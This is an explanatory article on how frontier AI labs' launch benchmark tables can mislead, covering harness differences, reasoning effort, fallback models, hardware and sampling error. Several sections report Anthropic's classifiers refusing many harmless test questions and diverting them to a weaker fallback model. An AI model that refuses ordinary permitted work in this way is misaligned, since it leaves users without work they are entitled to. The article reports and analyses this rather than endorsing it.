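# Benchmark claims in frontier AI model launches: how leads over rivals are measured and how they can mislead

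## What a launch table contains and who produces the scores

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one, it usually publishes a table of the model's benchmark scores alongside those of older models and competitors' models. This launch table is the main evidence for the company's claim that it leads its rivals. The margin of a lead is the difference between two models' scores on one benchmark, in percentage points unless the benchmark uses another scale.

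OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a 40-row table. The table is a good example because its footnotes give more detail than usual about where many of the numbers came from.

### How one score arises

SRE-Bench, one row of that table, tests whether a model can work out what a program does from its compiled file, without the source code. For each task in a test like this, the tester sends the model a prompt containing the instruction and any files it needs. The model works on the task, often over many steps, and a grader marks its output. The score is the average mark over all the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page that carries the table.

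The tester makes choices at each step. A grader can be a person, a program that compares the output with an answer key, or another AI model. For HealthBench Professional, a row in the health group, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 grade the answers and adjusted the scores for length. Some scoring rules give partial credit, as in the OSWorld 2.0 row, while others are strict. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, on which a single invented citation reduces a submission's score to zero on the main measure.

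Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and whether it must succeed once or every time. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. On a spreadsheet test called AA-AnalystAgent, IBTimes UK notes, OpenAI reported that the later GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five of five attempts. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$ and its chance of succeeding every time is $p^k$. With $p = 0.8$, the model has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries and about a 33% chance of succeeding on all five of five.

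By the same formula, Sol's single-attempt rate of 55.9% on SRE-Bench would have risen to about 96% within four attempts if every task had been equally hard for it. The actual rate was 68.7%, which means its failures were concentrated on certain tasks. Sol failed nearly a third of the tasks on all four attempts, so the extra attempts helped little.

The software around the model during a test is the harness. It includes the prompts, the tools, the handling of memory and the limits on time and turns, and it can move a score a long way. OpenAI built a version of a hacking test, ExploitBench, from 20 software vulnerabilities of June to August 2026. Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of vulnerabilities out of 20, so OpenAI presumably averaged over repeated runs.)

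Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model spends before it answers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, lists five levels for that model: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level can change which model leads. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the company's Intelligence Index at max, first of 74 models, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. The newsletter thezvi points out that Fable 5.2 drops to 62 at xhigh and ties with GPT-6.2 Astra.

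Whether the tasks are public also matters. Anyone can inspect and rerun a public set, but its questions may end up in a model's training data. The owner of a held-out set keeps it private to prevent this. OpenAI built the summer version of ExploitBench because of a related worry that exposure to older, published vulnerabilities might have affected the results on the original.

### Who runs the tests

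Developers, benchmark owners and independent evaluators all produce scores, and the Astra table includes some from each. OpenAI measured its own models, in its research environment or through the interface it sells to programmers, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. It also ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional. The creators of OSWorld 2.0 reproduced the Claude score on that benchmark for their official leaderboard. The Claude scores on BenchCAD reflect three changes to the test, which Anthropic describes in its system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards). Two other rows are indexes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers.

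A developer has an interest in the result and access that nobody else has. OpenAI ran Astra on the original ExploitBench without the safeguards of the public product, and Astra scored 100%. Customers could not reproduce that score because the public version refuses to write working exploits. Some rows in a launch table therefore cannot be checked independently unless the developer gives an outsider access.

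Benchmark owners write the tasks, choose the official settings and often keep a leaderboard. One is the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the foundation calls Astra the best model it has tested. The roles often overlap. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests other companies' models and also owns the FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI wrote several of the tests on which it reports leads.

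Independent evaluators choose one procedure and apply it to every model, and they sell none of the models themselves. They rated Astra less favorably than OpenAI did. On launch day, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Artificial Analysis as finding that Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1, and also trailed a new model from Meta. Lee of Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranked Astra first overall on the institute's capabilities index, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

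Independent evaluators also tend to report details that launch tables omit. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives most scores with an error range and a rank (for example, 76.73% ± 2.13, second of 42 models). It also states the effort setting, which was max. OpenAI's table has no error ranges.

But outsiders can only test what a developer lets them access. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because the model refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. When another model answers a request that the first model's safeguards blocked, this is called a fallback. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score listed for Fable would have measured Opus. Artificial Analysis now includes the fallback in its label, listing its Fable 5.2 result as "Max,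 Default Fallback".

### The layout of the GPT-6 Astra table

The 40 rows fall into nine groups: computer use, professional work, coding, academic tests, science and health, cybersecurity, alignment (whether the model stays within its instructions and tells the truth about its work), long context, and abstract reasoning. Two of the six columns show OpenAI's own models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The other four show rivals: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google.

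Of the 160 cells for rival scores (four rivals across 40 rows), 71 are filled. The Gemini column has eight scores. In 13 rows no rival has a score, so Astra is compared only with its predecessor or with nothing. OpenAI says it left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions, but it gives no reason for most of the other gaps.

Astra can be compared with a rival in the remaining 27 rows. It leads in 21, ties with Fable 5 in one (ARC-AGI-1, at 98.5%) and trails in five.

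| Row that Astra loses | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) | −7.8 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) | −4.5 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 (Claude Opus 5) | −1.1 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Claude Fable 5) | −0.4 |
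| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) | −0.2 |

OpenAI deserves credit for including these rows, and they are a good place to start for a reader who wants to know where a new model is weak. Three of the five are in the coding group, which has only six rows. On the same page, OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Two of the three coding deficits are tiny, so the table doesn't settle whether that is true, but it fits Epoch's finding better than OpenAI's claim.

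Eleven of the 17 footnotes affect how to interpret a score. According to one, Astra received an extra message on FrontierCode, with instructions that included avoiding needless test files and following the codebase's conventions. OpenAI says it did not tune the message to the test. According to another, two rows of "Fable" scores come from Mythos, the same Anthropic model with fewer safeguards. A third is about the harness used for Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. The other six cover unrelated matters, such as proofs about prime numbers and the timing of demonstration videos.

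The most important note is an unnumbered one below the table, where OpenAI states that scores "are the maximum at any effort". Each score is therefore the best result from the effort settings tried, and two scores in the same column may come from different settings. A reader cannot tell which setting produced a score or what it would cost to get the same performance.

### The wording of the claims and the people who use them

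OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and "the world's best computer use model". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nine months earlier, Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) paraphrased OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.2 beat all existing models "by a substantial margin" across a wide range of tasks.

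There is no agreed definition of how large a lead must be to count as substantial, or of how many benchmarks a model must lead to be the best in the world. "State of the art" requires only the top score, so in the Astra table it would cover both a 0.3-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on the coding test DeepSWE and a 75.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5 on SRE-Bench. The evidence Kahn cites for GPT-5.2 includes GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, on which GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those gaps look large, but whether a gap is larger than chance and whether it matters in use are separate questions.

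Reports of a lead can leave the unit unclear. Kahn writes that GPT-5.2, which scored 55.6% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, did "more than 12% better" than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's score would be about 43% if that means percentage points and just under 50% if it means a relative improvement.

Journalists are the first to use these numbers, often on the company's schedule. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, notes that VentureBeat received OpenAI's launch materials in advance and that OpenAI held a closed press briefing on launch day. Few outlets have time to rerun the benchmarks, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for programmers, warns readers to treat the vendors' figures as claims rather than independent test results.

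Launch tables also matter to buyers. Kahn describes the GPT-5.2 benchmarks as tests of interest to enterprise customers. At the time, Anthropic had by some figures overtaken OpenAI among companies that buy coding models. Investors read the tables too, or read about them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* presents Claude Fable 5.2's scores as good news for Anthropic's stock market debut, planned for that same month.

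### The launches of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic's June page for Claude Fable 5 compared the model with competitors in a table. TecAdmin's account of the Fable 5.2 launch draws on a similar table, in which Anthropic lists its scores beside those of rivals. The table also shows Fable 5.2 behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 51.4% to Gemini's 53.9%.

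OpenAI shifted the emphasis to cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with a claim of better results from fewer output tokens, the units of text customers pay for. The newsletter thezvi lists nine benchmarks that OpenAI showed as graphs. In most of them, the Claude and GPT models have similar top scores, but the GPT models reach any given score at a much lower price. Some other graphs include only OpenAI models. Graphs of this kind address one complaint about the September table by showing what each level of performance costs, and they also give OpenAI a second way to claim a lead. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK adds that the comparison used Astra at xhigh and Fable at max, and that Astra was scored on 122 tasks but Fable on 113, because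 the benchmark's leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced Fable.

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2, but agreed that OpenAI's models held most of the frontier of score against cost.

Launch tables are also hard to compare with one another, even when they use the same version of a benchmark. OpenAI's September table lists GPT-6 Astra at 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific research workflows. Hindustan Times's November report on the Fable 5.2 launch lists the same model at 68.1% and Claude Mythos 5.2 at 74.6%. A week later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI claimed a new high on this benchmark for GPT-6.2 Astra, 9 points above GPT-6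 Astra. That would put GPT-6.2 Astra at 73.6% if the baseline is the September score, which is below Mythos 5.2, or at 77.1% if it is the November score, which is above it. Artificial Analysis does place OpenAI first on this benchmark, so the claim may well be right, but a reader with only the published scores could not have known which baseline to use.

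## Check that both scores come from the same test

Two scores on the same named benchmark can come from different tests. For a fair comparison, both models need the same harness, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts, time and turn limits, version and subset of the tasks, grader, and treatment of safeguards. If any of these differ, the margin reflects the test conditions as well as the models. Developers often copy rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications or from a leaderboard, which makes mismatches likely. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has several. Most are small or hard to estimate, but one more than doubled a lead.

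### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest test, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, so a model that reaches a solution through a lot of trial and error scores lower than one that learns the game quickly.

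OpenAI's table lists 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The other two scores come from ARC Prize's harness, without those changes, which OpenAI does not mention in the footnote.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Sol writes private reasoning before each move. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. With retained reasoning, the earlier reasoning stays in the conversation.

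Compaction, which replaces older material with a summary, matters in long games because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. ARC Prize's harness instead deleted the oldest messages when a conversation passed 175,000 characters, including the model's first observations of the game.

OpenAI tested the same Sol model on the public games with and without the two settings. With them, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

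The result also casts doubt on an earlier explanation for GPT-5.5's score of 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributed the score to the model's own weaknesses. In one game, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the right mechanism but kept drifting to other theories instead of committing to a plan. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning after each move could cause much the same behavior, although OpenAI ran its experiment on Sol, not GPT-5.5.

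The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% against the 30.2% of Opus 5. That comparison mixes two harnesses and also two sets of games, because ARC Prize takes its official scores from a semi-private set. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private ones. (In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as the harder set and expects the opposite pattern, so a reader can't easily convert one kind of score into the other.)

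When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two ways. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which in Astra's case means keeping the private reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores at every effort level, from which the gap in points follows:

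| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Across effort levels, its scores span 45 points on the Standard harness but only about three on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores may mean little. Chance might also have contributed to Astra scoring lower on the Standard harness at low effort than with no reasoning at all. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level, with runs costing $17,332 to $23,457, compared with $26,098 to $49,791 on the Standard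 harness.

Astra's lead over its rivals depends heavily on the harness. With the Standard harness for all three models, Astra beats Opus 5 by 32.5 points and Sol by 54.9. In the launch table, the gaps are 69.7 and 92.1 points. ARC Prize's post has no Provider Adapter scores for Opus 5 or Sol to compare with Astra's 99.9%. Astra is well ahead of both on this evidence, but with the same harness its lead over Opus 5 is less than half the gap in the table.

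The mixed comparison spread quickly. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage put 99.9% next to 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The claim that Astra reached human parity has the same limitation, because Astra was running on the Provider Adapter when it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### The case for each harness

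ARC Prize wants a shared interface so that only the model varies between runs. Its Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the foundation argues that a generally intelligent system should manage with that and decide for itself what to write down. It also worries that harnesses can hide human work. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategy for the familiar game evidently came from the people who wrote the harness.

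OpenAI replies that a minimal interface is not neutral if it removes something a model relies on. The company trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, also keep that reasoning. A score obtained without it therefore reflects a setup that few customers would use. OpenAI also says it has traced surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark to the same cause.

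François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this in the reply that The Decoder reported. He ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can turn on, which include retained reasoning and compaction. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

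Even the Standard comparison may have favored Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the dispute in July was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, Sol's 7.8% was too low relative to Opus 5's 30.2%.

Both kinds of score are useful, for different purposes. A company that plans to build on OpenAI's interface with both settings on should care more about the 99.9%. It still can't use that number to choose between Astra and Opus 5 unless someone gives Opus 5 the equivalent features from Anthropic. How much Opus 5 would gain is unknown, but there is clearly room: TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. (That harness may be more specialized than anything Chollet would permit, so it doesn't settle the matter.)

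Tools make this problem worse. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Launch tables usually mark tool use in the row name, as OpenAI does with "Humanity's Last Exam (w/ tools)", a test of expert knowledge. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 63.8% on that test, while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 53% for the same model with its own procedure. A reader who compared two models by taking one's score from OpenAI and the other's from Artificial Analysis could create or erase a lead of ten points.

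### Refusals and fallback in Claude Fable 5

Safeguards can change which model is tested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used programs called classifiers to screen each prompt for risky content before it reached the model. The classifiers targeted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models, but they also blocked many harmless test questions.

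In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged prompts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the switch appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Through the interface for programmers, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and the evaluator could then turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure.

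Artificial Analysis used the fallback and published a blended score. Fable 5 came first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of the best model from another company. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic had said that fallback would occur in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figures are consistent because benchmarks contain far more expert biology and chemistry than ordinary use does. As a result, Opus 4.8 contributes more to a blended benchmark score than it would to most customers' use.

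Vals AI also ran Fable 5 with the fallback because, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model refused so many questions related to biology and cybersecurity. It then published another set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives nearly the same score on Vals AI's overall index with the fallback (75.14%) as without it (74.92%). But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% and second place with the fallback to 55.56% and 94th place without it.

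If both GPQA scores come from the same answers, the 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in place of Fable 5, which would be about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. Neither score shows how well Fable 5 knows graduate-level science, because the 93.18% includes another model's answers and the 55.56% counts blocked questions as wrong.

Agents' Last Exam tried to separate the two models' results. The test is co-led by RDI, a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund it. It reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, its pass rate was 22.8%, close to the 23.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above the 15.8% of Opus 4.8. On tasks where the safeguards had diverted work to Opus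 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Across all tasks, it was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

This is the most informative of the three methods, provided that the evaluators score the rival on the same reduced set. The tasks that get past a safeguard are not a random sample and may be easier or harder than the rest. OpenAI's November comparison on the same benchmark scored GPT-6.2 Astra on 122 tasks but Claude Fable 5.2 on only 113. Astra would probably still have led on the same 113 tasks. If it scored about 60%, as its predecessor did in September, and earned full marks on all nine tasks missing from Fable's set, removing them would lower its score by about 3 points, less than its 5.5-point lead.

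Safeguards can also change while a model's name stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again with added safeguards. *Fable 5 is back*, by the AI evaluation company Mercor, compares the two releases on Mercor's own tests. Fable 5's score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on the part of the software engineering test that involves diagnosing faults from a running system's records. Its score on the part about connecting systems fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%, and on a separate test of office work it solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246. A launch table that lists "Claude Fable 5" without a date could refer to either version.

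The problem persisted in September, when Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 with two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, 23 of 267 attempts used a fallback. The score was 85.02% with the fallbacks and 79.03% when tasks that used them counted as failures. On the benchmark that Vals AI lists as SRE Bench, 195 of 262 attempts used a fallback, and counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

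*Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that no method removes the difficulty. A score measured without the classifiers describes a model the public cannot use, and a score measured with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. The blended score at default settings is probably closest to what a buyer will get, as long as their work resembles the benchmark's mix of topics. A biology laboratory would do better to look at the refusal rate.

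### What the footnotes change

OpenAI dealt with Anthropic's safeguards in three ways in a single table. It let Opus 5 answer the HealthBench Professional questions that Fable 5.1 refused. It left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests. It printed scores from the less restricted Mythos in the Fable columns for ScreenSpot-Pro, a computer-use test, and ExploitGym, a hacking test.

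The substitution on ExploitGym is more defensible than it looks, because OpenAI tested Astra there without the public product's safeguards, and comparing it with the fully guarded Fable would have been unfair. Astra scored 42.4% and the Mythos counterpart of Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%. These scores compare what the models can do with most restrictions removed, not the products customers can use.

Another mismatch is ExploitGym's time limit. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol but does not mention removing it for the Claude models. It says its models work fast enough that this has little effect. That seems plausible for a 12-point lead, but OpenAI gives no score with the limit in place, so readers can't check.

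According to the footnote for BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the Claude models took the test with three modifications by Anthropic. OpenAI does not state whether Astra took that version or the original. If Astra took the original, its 11.6-point lead over Fable 5.1 (95.9% to 84.3%) compares results on two versions of the test. Developers often modify a benchmark to repair faulty tasks, which would tend to raise scores. If Anthropic's modifications were repairs of this kind, and Astra took the test without them, the margin would understate Astra's lead. A reader would have to check Anthropic's system card to find out what the modifications were.

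OpenAI was more careful with OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on a computer's desktop. Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading in its Fable 5.1 system card. Instead of using those figures, OpenAI used a Claude score that the benchmark's creators had reproduced with the official settings. The row's label gives the test version, the subset (tasks that work without internet access) and the scoring rule (partial credit). These details make Astra's 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 (72.6% to 70.2%) much easier to interpret than the BenchCAD margin, although the lead is also much smaller.

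Snorkel AI's list gives credit only for fully completed tasks, and it puts Opus 5 at 44.33% on OSWorld 2.0. Anyone who compared that figure with Astra's 72.6% would see a misleading 28-point lead. Scores on this test also depend on the effort setting, but more effort doesn't always raise them. Opus 5 scored 36.89% at high, 33.33% at xhigh and 44.33% at max.

OpenAI lists Astra at 59.3% and Opus 5 at 55.5% on Agents' Last Exam without naming the scoring rule. Snorkel AI's list, which ranks models by pass rate, has them at 34.2% and 32.2%. Astra leads on both lists, but by 3.8 points on OpenAI's and 2.0 points on Snorkel AI's.

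Astra received an extra message on FrontierCode, a coding test, and the footnote doesn't mention whether the other models did. OpenAI says it uses a similar message in Codex, so the instructions are realistic for its customers. But if Sol ran without the message, some of Astra's 5.8-point improvement over Sol on the main version of the test may come from better instructions. The message may also have helped Astra against the Claude models if they ran without it. Astra trails Fable 5 by 0.2 points even with the message, and in that case it might trail by more without it.

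The figures in a launch table can also change after publication, so the date on which a reader consulted it matters. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered figures. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. With Astra at 97.6%, Astra's lead was about 10, 20 or 15 points, depending on the date. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run, which would not easily explain a drop of nearly ten points.

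OpenAI sent journalists an earlier draft of the page that gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. In ARC Prize's results, that is the Provider Adapter score at max effort. The published 99.9% is the score at high effort, the highest-scoring of the six effort levels.

### Limits, hardware and versions

Footnotes omit some differences in test conditions. They usually give the number of attempts, and they should, since Sol gained 12.8 points on SRE-Bench from three extra tries. Limits on output length are less visible. Terminal-Bench's maintainers report in their notes on version 4.0 that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes failed because it ran out of output tokens. They had not turned on the setting that allows 128,000 output tokens, the limit Vals AI used when it tested the Fable models.

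The computer a test runs on also matters. Older benchmarks grade only a model's answer, but in an agentic test the model installs software, runs programs and corrects its mistakes over many steps. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six computing resource setups, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. The strictest setup gave each task exactly the recommended resources and shut it down if it exceeded them even briefly, while the most generous had no cap.

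Claude's score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Anthropic calculates that if resources had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It attributes most of the increase to fewer technical failures. Raising the limits to three times the recommended amount cut the share of tasks that failed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because Claude would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above that level, technical failures fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory let Claude use methods that had been impossible before.

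In one task, for example, AI models have to fit a statistical model. Some begin by installing a large set of standard data science packages. Under tight memory limits, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the AI model has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory. A change of hardware can therefore favor one AI model over another, not just raise or lower every score.

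The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in existing software. Anthropic tested different amounts of memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. It also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, perhaps because its service responds more slowly when busy, but it did not measure this. All the rigorous tests used Claude models, so the size of the effect on other models is uncertain.

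Anthropic advises doubting any lead under 3 points on an agentic leaderboard until the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the processor and memory limits for version 4.0. They also gave every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never exceed, removed eight tasks and fixed 19.

Changes like these make scores from different versions incomparable, so the maintainers now number each release to show what testers need to redo. If the first digit changes, testers must run the models again. If the second changes, they can regrade the old answers, and if only the third changes, the old scores still hold.

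The scores of Sol and Fable 5 show why this check is necessary. On version 3.0, Snorkel AI lists Sol at 34.6% and Fable 5 at 34.1%. On version 4.0, OpenAI lists Sol at 37.3% and Fable 5 at 44.5%. Fable 5 gained more than 10 points without any announced improvement to the model, and went from nearly tied with Sol to 7 points ahead. Some of the change may come from a different harness, since the two sets of scores have different publishers.

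The harness especially complicates comparisons on Terminal-Bench because each leaderboard entry pairs a model with the agent software that runs it. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* lists only the best pair for each model. A model that many teams have entered with many agents therefore has more chances at a high score than one with a single entry. Epoch AI also notes that some agents adjust the reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't control or even see.

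Anthropic's 3-point threshold is a rough guide, but most of the coding margins in the Astra table fall below it. These include Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, its narrow lead on DeepSWE, and its three coding deficits. The only coding margin above the threshold is its 6.1-point lead on database migration, a test OpenAI wrote itself.

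## Work out whether the gap is larger than chance

Even on the same test under the same conditions, the better of two models doesn't always score higher. A margin can be meaningful because it is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce, because it is large enough to matter to users, or because the same model would still lead if the testers had made other reasonable choices.

On a test with tens of thousands of questions, a gap of half a point can easily exceed chance and still make no difference to a user. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) therefore suggests an indifference margin. Testers decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter, then test whether the gap exceeds that amount instead of zero. The paper's example uses 2 points. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) uses the same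 figure as a default, but the right margin depends on the task. A company that processes a million invoices a year might well care about half a point, which could mean 5,000 invoices.

Scores on DeepSWE, the coding test on which Astra narrowly leads, shifted when the benchmark was revised. *DeepSWE v1.1* compares the scores of ten combinations of model and effort level before and after the revision. The order at the top stayed the same, but scores moved by 3.3 points on average, and one rose by 9.1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort went from 3 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort to 2 points ahead. Some of that movement was probably chance, so a reader needs to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

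### The error in a single score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ unrelated tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The score will be within about two standard errors of the model's true success rate 95% of the time. The true rate is the share the model would solve of all the tasks that could have been on the test. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, $n$, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

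DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to Epoch AI, so the standard error is 4.1 points for Astra's score of 74.1% and 4.2 points for Sol's 72.7%. For two separate scores, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is 5.9 points here. Astra leads Sol by 1.4 points, or fewer than two tasks. That is about a quarter of the standard error of the difference, so two equally good models would often differ by more than 1.4 points.

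Astra's lead over its closest rival from another company, Gemini 3.8 Flash, amounts to a third of one task.

The figure of 5.9 points is too high, though, because it doesn't account for the models working on the same tasks and probably attempting each one several times. Both make the comparison more precise.

### Comparing the models task by task

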